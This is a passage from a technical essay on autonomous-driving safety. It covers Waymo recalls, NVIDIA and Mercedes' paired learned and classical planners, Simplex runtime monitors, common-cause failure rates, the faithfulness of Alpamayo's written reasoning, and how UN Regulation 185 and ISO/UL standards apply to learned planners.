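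The next recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

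Part of that explanation resembles the school-bus fault, since in both cases the system could prioritise a reasonable aim over a more important one. Failing to recognise the zone would be a perception problem, which better priorities would not fix. The June update addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight and making the car slow down when it might be in one.

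*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. In another case, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised Waymo's injury crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways.

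In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes and, separately, because its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. In August, Waymo had given police hand signals as an example of what its slower, language-trained network helps the car understand. It is not clear whether that network misinterpreted the signals, gave its hint too late or gave a correct hint that the planner did not follow. Waymo had already updated the software for police signals when it filed the recall. Rivers reports that at the end of November it was still working on a lasting remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

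## NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz: a learned planner and a classical planner side by side

When a checker rejects a trajectory, the car needs another one to follow. NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, gets it from a second complete driving system. A learned planner does most of the driving, while a classical planner runs alongside it and can take over.

The software first went on sale in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, under the name MB.Drive Assist Pro. It follows a navigation route through city streets, changing lanes, turning and stopping at traffic lights. According to La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, it launched in China and North America, and Mercedes planned to offer it to selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026. The companies have often called it "Level 2++", which is not an official level. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it.

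### Two stacks in one car

NVIDIA uses "stack" to mean a full set of driving software, from perception to planning. The end-to-end stack is a network that turns sensor data and the navigation route into a trajectory. Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, reports that this stack relies mainly on cameras, with some radar and ultrasonic sensors but no lidar.

The classical stack has its own perception and planning software, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. It detects signs, predicts collisions and enforces written constraints. Many American junctions allow a right turn on a red light, but in Se's example a sign forbids it. The learned planner might find a gap in the traffic and plan the turn anyway, and the classical stack would block it. Marco Pavone, a researcher at NVIDIA, says the company wants such safeguards because end-to-end systems "preclude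 traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers can't verify each part separately and then combine the results.

NVIDIA's staff have described the choice between the stacks in three ways. In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the learned planner drive when confidence is high and otherwise hands over to the classical stack. Sarah Tariq, who leads the driving software, said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the learned planner's, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). In the third description, the example of the forbidden turn, the classical stack can veto the learned planner's choice.

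If the learned planner were confident about the forbidden turn, a confidence test would allow it. A score that combines safety and comfort might also allow it, depending on the weights, so only the veto would reliably stop it. The car may combine all three, but NVIDIA has not explained how. It also hasn't said how the evaluator measures confidence, how often the classical stack takes over, or whether the two stacks use different sensors. The hardware is unclear too, because RoboHorizon reports one Orin processor and Huang mentioned two. If both stacks run on one processor, a single hardware fault could stop them both.

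Outside assessments do not fill these gaps. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) cites an assessment by the certification body TÜV Rheinland and the CLA's award as best performer of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme. Euro NCAP tests crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, but not the choice between two planners in city traffic. *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the companies' announcement of the extension in October 2026 included no independent safety results.

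On La Rocco's test drive in Berlin, the car coped with reversing lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks without the driver having to step in. But it made one right turn so boldly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. An outsider can't tell whether the classical stack failed to predict the conflict, classified the gap as acceptable or planned the turn itself.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of pairing a capable controller with a trustworthy one is much older than DRIVE AV. Lui Sha pioneered it for control systems under the name Simplex, which he described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In Simplex, a high-performance but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the system gets close to an unsafe state. *Synergistic Simplex* (Ayoosh Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design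 and a recent extension that Sha helped develop.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Formally, engineers need a set *R* of recoverable states such that

$$x_t\in R\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the simple controller has a safe action that gives } x_{t+1}\in R$$

The complex controller may act only if its action also leaves the system in *R*. It follows by induction that a system that starts in *R* never leaves it. The Munich group uses the same kind of induction for its fail-safe trajectories.

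Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its simple controller can brake at 6 m/s². The car needs about 19 m to stop. But if switching from the learned planner to that controller takes 0.3 seconds, and the planner is accelerating at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the car needs about 25 m. A rule that triggered the switch only when the obstacle was 19 m away would let the car hit it at about 31 km/h.

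Huang's description differs from Simplex in two ways. First, it bases the switch between planners on confidence, whereas Simplex bases it on whether the backup can still recover. A learned planner can be confidently wrong, and by the time its confidence drops, the classical planner may have no safe way out. Second, the backup in Simplex is simple enough to verify. NVIDIA's classical stack, which Huang said took six or seven years to build, has to perceive and drive through a city. It can therefore do more than stop the car, which matters on a motorway or a railway crossing, but it is also much harder to verify. Huang called the stack "fully traceable", which should help engineers find out why it made a decision but does not prove that the decision is safe.

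### When both planners fail together

The main safety argument for two stacks is that they rarely fail at the same moment. Suppose the learned planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and the classical stack fails, for any reason, to take over in time after one in 1,000 of those mistakes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, there is one unhandled failure in 10 million hours.

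But some causes can affect both. Low sun can blind cameras that both stacks use, and a wrong map can mislead both planners. Two teams may also work from a list of requirements that leaves out the same situation. If *λ* is the rate of dangerous mistakes, *β* is the share with a cause that also blinds the checker, and *q* is the share of the others that the checker misses, the rate of unhandled failures is

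$$r=\lambda\,[\,\beta+(1-\beta)\,q\,]$$

If *β* is 0.1, *r* is about one in 100,000 hours, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. At 25 miles per hour, that is one unhandled failure every 2.5 million miles instead of every 250 million.

The table shows the average time between unhandled failures for two checkers, one of which misses a hundred times fewer of the independent mistakes:

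| Share of mistakes with a common cause | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Checker misses 1 in 100,000 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours | 1 billion hours |
| 0.1% | 5 million hours | 9.9 million hours |
| 1% | 910,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 99,000 hours | 100,000 hours |

When a tenth of the mistakes share a cause, the better checker makes almost no difference. The developer would do better to make the stacks less alike, for example by giving the checker a different type of sensor. Mercedes and NVIDIA plan to do some of this in an S-Class intended for Level 4 robotaxi service. The car will have redundant computers and will add lidar to the cameras and radar, according to Soares in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera, but lidar doesn't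 help when both stacks get a traffic rule wrong.

In the CLA, the driver is a third safeguard. Drivers can catch mistakes that both stacks miss, but they are not fully independent either, because the sun can blind them and the cameras at the same time.

Measuring *β* is difficult because the learned planner rarely makes mistakes. By the formula for event-free miles, a developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than one mistake in 1,000 needs about 3,000 real mistakes, all of them caught. At one mistake in 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. Engineers can create artificial faults in the learned planner much faster, but testing with them mainly measures *q*. Deleting a pedestrian from the learned planner's output doesn't affect what the checker detects, whereas fog might hide the pedestrian from both.

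### False alarms and abrupt switching

A checker that tests ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the checker will give one every 28 hours, or 360 for every real mistake in the example above. If the car brakes hard each time and one false alarm in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the checker will cause a crash about every 28,000 hours. These crashes would be more frequent than the unhandled failures in any row of the table, though most would probably be less serious.

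Se noticed some unnecessary braking and hesitation on the ride in San Francisco but did not say which stack was responsible. Uber's engineers worried about the same problem when they delayed their car's emergency braking by a second.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms before switching planners. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for end-to-end systems that predicts movements over the next three seconds and keeps a short list of its latest results. A predicted collision counts as an alarm only if it is no further away than in the previous prediction. When the number of alarms on the list passes a threshold, a fallback planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model takes over. The learned planner regains control only after it makes several safe proposals in a row, which stops the car from switching back and forth between planners.

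Wang and colleagues added the monitor to three learned systems in simulation, including UniAD. It prevented 64% of the violations, such as collisions and running red lights, and more than doubled the average driving score. But if the monitor checks 20 times a second and needs six alarms before a takeover, the takeover comes at least a quarter of a second after the first alarm. A car at 15 m/s travels almost 4 m in that time, and a Simplex switching rule has to account for that distance.

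Switching is harder in the middle of a manoeuvre. Quartz describes a demonstration ride in which the CLA came up behind a stopped delivery van while a bus was approaching. Suppose the learned planner has started to pull out when the evaluator's confidence in it falls too low. The classical planner might have waited behind the van, but it now has to plan from a position halfway into the oncoming lane. The evaluator therefore needs to confirm, before the car pulls out, that the classical planner could still return it to its lane. The new trajectory should also match the old one for the first fraction of a second, as successive plans did in Bertha, or the steering will jerk.

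The evaluator has to judge each trajectory on its merits, not by whether the two planners agree. One planner may wait behind the van and the other may pass it, and both choices can be safe. If the evaluator treated every difference as a fault, it would constantly interrupt the learned planner. The planners may also agree on an unsafe trajectory because both missed the same cyclist. Since the evaluator has to judge safety itself, it needs a safety argument too.

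The evaluator's definition of safety may also be too narrow. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that led it to skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. The car completed 44% of its trips both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor that checked only for immediate driving dangers. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could finish the trip raised this to 73%. The test used a simple motorway simulator, but the same gap matters on real roads. A checker that looks only for collisions might let a robotaxi enter an empty lane that is closed for roadworks, as Waymo's cars did.

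### Letting the checker use learned outputs

Engineers usually keep the learned planner's outputs away from the checker, so that a mistake in one cannot spread to the other. But the checker then has less information about the scene and brakes more often than it needs to. *Synergistic Simplex* relaxes this separation and sets out when doing so is safe.

Its starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which the checker detects obstacles with lidar and a geometric algorithm instead of a trained network. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

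$$y\ge kx+b$$

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm. With *k* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.2 m, for instance, the checker would detect anything at least 0.7 m tall at 50 m. This limit sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the checker detects, the checker stops the car. But the checker has no lane information, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

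Bansal and colleagues add a link in each direction. Through the first, the checker tells the learned planner which constraint it has broken and asks for another plan:

1. If the original plan passes the check, the car follows it.
2. If not, the planner tries again with the constraint. If the new plan passes, the car follows that.
3. If the new plan fails too, the checker carries out its own safe action.

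The proof goes through the three cases. In the first two, the car follows a plan that has passed the check, which by assumption never approves an unsafe plan. In the third, a safe action exists because the car is still in a recoverable state.

The second link gives the checker lane positions from the learned system. The checker still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further to the side. The link is allowed because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, in that neither uses the other's output. The checker may not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both the checker and the detector. Bansal and colleagues also exclude anything computed from the detector's results, because that would create a loop that their proof doesn't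 cover.

The guarantee is that if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, the fault cannot cause a system failure. Perception Simplex has the same guarantee. The difference appears when both kinds of detection fail. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a lane error causes a system failure directly, *f*<sub>2</sub> the probability that an obstacle error does so if the checker doesn't stop it, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the probability that a lane error misleads the checker. With example values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the probability of a system failure is:

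| Design | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f*<sub>1</sub> | 0.2 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> | 0.4 |
| No checker | *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> | 0.6 |

Bansal and colleagues argue that neither design's guarantee covers this extra risk, and that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. That is true, but the link creates a new way to crash. A lane error could make the checker treat an obstacle straight ahead as if it were in the next lane, and the car would then coast towards it instead of braking. In their test system, one end-to-end network also detects both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data. Neither detection uses the other's output, but bad weather or a gap in the training data could make both wrong, which is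 the common-cause problem again.

The group tested the second link in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs per design in each situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With an obstacle in the next lane, none of the designs crashed, but Perception Simplex finished only 10% of the runs because it kept stopping. Synergistic Simplex finished 70%, taking about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned system alone.

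The end-to-end network in CARLA could not accept constraints from the checker, so the group tested the first link separately, with a different planner in nuPlan. There the car got past the missed obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. All the obstacles were stationary, and the proof assumes that the sensors work perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover a pedestrian walking into the road. NVIDIA has not said whether its own learned planner can replan when the classical stack rejects its plan, or whether the classical stack uses any of the learned planner's outputs.

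### Alpamayo's written reasons

NVIDIA's end-to-end stack uses Alpamayo, a family of models that take in camera images and text and produce a trajectory and a written explanation. At a crossing, the explanation might be that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian is about to step out. Huang argued that most rare situations are combinations of ordinary ones, so a model that can reason through the parts does not have to be trained on every combination.

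The CLA does not run the published Alpamayo models. Se cites NVIDIA's warning that Alpamayo is not a complete driving stack and has not gone through the validation that a production car needs. Version 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters, and Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*. Like Waymo's teacher models, they are used to train smaller models that fit in a car, so an explanation generated by the larger model does not explain what the smaller model in the car did.

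A written explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. Huang said that Alpamayo reasons about an action before taking it, so the text could influence the trajectory. But the model could also choose the trajectory from the camera images alone, and the text would then be as unreliable as the explanations from Tesla's network. Training may encourage unfaithful explanations if people write the examples after watching recorded drives, because they are guessing at another driver's reasons and the model learns to produce similar guesses.

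There is little public evidence either way, and Se leaves open how much of such an explanation is faithful. NVIDIA gives developers one score for how closely the trajectory matches a recording and another for the quality of the reasoning. A model could score well on both even if its reasoning had no effect on the trajectory.

Two experiments would help developers test whether the car's stated reason explains its behaviour. Suppose the car stops at a crossing behind another vehicle and explains that it is waiting for a pedestrian. Developers could remove the pedestrian from a simulated copy of the scene, changing nothing else. If the car still stops in the same way, it may be reacting to the brake lights ahead, and might not stop for a pedestrian when no vehicle is in front. ChauffeurNet describes a similar test that removed a stop sign. The second experiment keeps the images the same and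 replaces the written reason with "the crossing is clear". If the trajectory doesn't change, the text had little influence on it.

If the trajectory does change, the explanation is more likely to be faithful, but an error in the explanation can then cause a wrong action. For example, the model might reason that a pedestrian is waiting for a bus, and so drive on as the pedestrian steps into the road. The classical stack should therefore check the trajectory against its own perception of the scene, however convincing the explanation is. NVIDIA also suggests using Alpamayo to build evaluators that use reasoning to judge driving. If the planner were also built from Alpamayo, it could share a flaw with the evaluators, as Waymo's planner and critic could.

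## The United Nations regulation on automated driving: one safety case for any architecture

In the CLA, a supervising driver can still catch errors that both planners miss. In many countries, a manufacturer that wants to sell a car that needs no supervising driver will first have to convince a government authority that the system is safe. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva, sets the common rules for this and approved the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the vehicles covered as cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. The rules exclude driver assistance, so they do not apply to MB.Drive Assist Pro or Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

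### Where the rules apply

The forum voted twice on the same rules because two treaties with different members govern vehicle regulation. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the older treaty, from 1958, has 62 parties, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU countries. Once one party approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks.

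For these countries the text will become UN Regulation No. 185, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the 62 parties on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. If adopted, it takes effect at the end of January 2027 and binds every party that has neither objected nor given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. Countries can still add conditions for using the cars. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, notes that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has its own authorisation and licensing requirements.

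The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second treaty, from 1998, which does not provide for mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to begin bringing the rules into national law, but may decline if it explains why in writing. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). China is writing mandatory standards based on the text, with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

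### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules set few pass-or-fail thresholds. According to Sidley's description of the January 2026 draft, the central requirement is a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to define the conditions in which the system will drive, identify the hazards in them and give evidence that it has dealt with those hazards.

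The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning procedures and responsibilities for controlling risk from development until the vehicles leave service. Internal and independent auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and public-road tests, and show that its simulator is credible. Authorities may run their own tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, report dangerous events and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

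The draft requires the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objects that nobody has defined how to measure this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal for the official guidance, under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the phrase. One manufacturer could compare its system with a model of a good driver and another could list the behaviours it expects, so two approved systems might have met different standards.

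The draft does not require a particular technology. The same requirements apply to a planner with written rules and to an end-to-end network, but the evidence that is easy to produce differs between the two.

### Four standards behind the evidence

Manufacturers produce much of this evidence by following voluntary industry standards. The oldest of the main four, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, where 3 means people could hardly ever prevent the harm). The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into a safety level, which gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

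Suppose a software fault cancels the car's braking in city traffic, and the hazard is rated 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If a supervising driver can usually brake instead, controllability might be 2, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is 3 and the hazard rises to ASIL D. Engineers then divide the safety goal into requirements for each component. For traceability, they link every requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to a test.

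Written rules suit this process well. A rule for crossings has one branch of code for "pedestrian waiting" and another for "nobody there", so a tool that measures which branches the tests have run will reveal a missing test. A neural network performs much the same multiplications in both cases, so a few images can run nearly all of its code while revealing very little about how it drives.

ISO 26262 offers a way round this by letting engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two independent components. One permitted split puts the full D requirement on one component and leaves the other at ordinary quality management. A developer could therefore put the D requirement on a checker and its fallback, and leave the learned planner at quality management. The split is invalid if a single cause can make both components fail.

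ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's movement history and delayed emergency braking because engineers had designed it to do so. The standard requires developers to look for conditions that expose such weaknesses, correct the known hazardous ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testers can use a proof's assumptions to decide what to test. The Munich group, for instance, assumes a default limit on how quickly a pedestrian can accelerate, so testers could test a scenario in which a child breaks into a run.

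ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components. Developers have to set safety requirements for the model and its data, such as how many night scenes or wheelchair users the data must contain, and then argue from evidence that the trained model meets them. The specification also applies to a car with a rule-based planner if a neural network detects the pedestrians.

UL 4600 concerns the safety case as a whole. Philip Koopman, whose group found the gap in the formula for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, led the drafting. The standard gives long lists of topics, and the safety case must cover each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a design or an acceptable crash rate.

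| Standard | Rule-based planner | Optimisation-based planner | Learning-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Trace requirements to rules and tests | Trace requirements to constraints, and show what happens if the solver is late | Verify the code that runs the network, and put the strictest requirements on a checker |
| ISO 21448 | Look for situations that no rule covers | Test wrong predictions and badly chosen weights | Test rare situations in closed loop |
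| ISO/PAS 8800 | Applies to learned perception | Applies to learned perception and prediction | Applies to the planner too |
| UL 4600 | Justify the choice of rules | Justify the assumptions behind each proof | Justify the choice of tests, and repeat the argument after retraining |

### One claim, three planners

Suppose a safety case contains the claim "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings". A reviewer cannot judge it without limits, so the manufacturer restricts it to marked crossings on dry roads at up to 50 km/h. It then divides the claim into four:

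1. The car detects the pedestrian in time.
2. It recognises that the pedestrian may cross.
3. The planner chooses to yield.
4. The brakes carry out the plan.

A car travelling at 50 km/h that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 26 m to stop, so "in time" means at least 26 m away.

If the manufacturer will accept one failure in a million encounters, it can divide that allowance among the four parts:

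$$P(\text{failure})\le p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4$$

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. If the planner gets a tenth of the allowance, it can fail at most once in 10 million encounters. Showing this through testing alone would take about 30 million encounters without a planning failure, by the formula for event-free miles. Inspecting the rules or proving a property can replace some of that testing.

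Neither helps with detection. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) use the example of a pedestrian crossing to point out that a car cannot directly measure its rate of missed pedestrians while driving. This limitation applies to all three families. Schubert and colleagues suggest using indirect signs, such as the perception network's estimated uncertainty, the weather and the time of day.

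A rule-based planner might have a rule to stop for anyone within 2 m of the crossing. The manufacturer can show the reviewer the rule, the traffic law behind it and tests with people standing 1.9 m and 2.1 m away. But someone jogging at 3 m/s from 3 m away reaches the crossing in one second, and the car needs about three seconds to stop. The claim is therefore false even though the code meets the requirement exactly.

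For an optimisation-based planner, engineers can offer a proof that its plans stay out of every place the pedestrian could reach, along with a check of each trajectory. But a plan can avoid a collision without yielding. If the pedestrian will reach the car's path in 3 seconds and the car will have passed that point in 2.5, the plan satisfies the collision constraint but takes the pedestrian's right of way. The engineers need another constraint that keeps the car off the crossing when someone wants to use it, and the car has to predict who wants to cross.

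For a learning-based planner, the main evidence is closed-loop testing, including tests on copies of scenes with the pedestrian removed. If the planner yields in all 3,000 test encounters, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. But if 30 of those encounters involved wheelchair users, we can conclude only that its failure rate for them is probably below about one in ten. Retraining the planner also weakens the evidence from these tests.

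An end-to-end system may have no separate detection step to test, so its developer has to test the whole claim. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million encounters without a failure. If 1,000 cars each met 50 pedestrians a day at crossings, they would reach that number in 60 days. That is feasible for a large fleet, as long as the software stays the same throughout and someone can reliably tell whether the car yielded each time.

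Monitoring after approval can test the claim further. Safety engineers attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to individual claims. For this claim, they might count how often the car brakes hard within 10 m of a crossing. If the count rises after an update, they can investigate without waiting for a collision.

### Approval before use, or recall afterwards

Under type approval, which the EU and many other parties to the 1958 treaty use, an authority examines a vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect, but no federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives. The Waymo software with the school-bus fault therefore went through only the company's own release process, and NHTSA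 learned of the fault after a car had driven past children.

Type approval might not have caught that fault either. A software update introduced it, and it appeared only when two features acted together. To catch it, an authority that had approved the original safety case would also have needed to examine the update and consider that combination. The duty to monitor and report would probably have been more useful. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

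The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global rules but opposes requiring approval before deployment in the United States. It argues that NHTSA has no legal power to require approval, that the resulting delays would hold back safer technology, and that no country has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. If the last point is right, the new regulation has a serious problem, because an authority that cannot judge the evidence may approve any safety case that is well presented.

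Leaving the judgement to the manufacturer does not supply the missing expertise. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, warns that a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" without independent evaluation. It also wants companies to report mileage as well as crashes. In July 2026 NHTSA began work on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs lists July 2027 as the end of the comment period, so American manufacturers will continue to certify their own vehicles for some time.

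### Can a learned planner meet standards built on traceability?

Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that following the industry's own standards is "the only viable way to get safety". He was talking about automated vehicles in general, but the standards are hardest to meet with learned planners. Koopman and Michael Wagner argued in 2016 that machine learning does not fit a process in which engineers trace written requirements through the design to the tests. For example, engineers cannot trace a requirement about crossings to a specific rule in a neural network, because the network has no separate rule for crossings.

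Tesla's Elluswamy makes the best opposing case, arguing that much of good driving is too hard to write down. If engineers cannot state how deep a puddle must be before the car should use the oncoming lane, tracing the code to their requirement shows only that the car follows a poor requirement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which accepts ISO 26262, says that extensive documentation can "freeze specifications" and slow the updates that improve a system.

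Elluswamy's argument is persuasive for puddles but weak for pedestrian crossings, because the requirement to yield to pedestrians is easy to write down and a developer can trace it to tests of any planner. The only link missing for an end-to-end network is the one between the requirement and the part of the design that meets it. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 both allow other evidence, so a learned planner could satisfy them.

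Without a separate checker, the harder problem is gathering enough evidence. ISO 26262's ASIL D target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The target does not apply to software, but showing the same rate for a network by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. Ten thousand cars driving day and night would need more than three years to complete those hours, and the network could not be retrained during that time. Koopman and Wagner suggested putting the safety requirements on a simpler monitor beside the complex software, though engineers would still have to write those requirements down.
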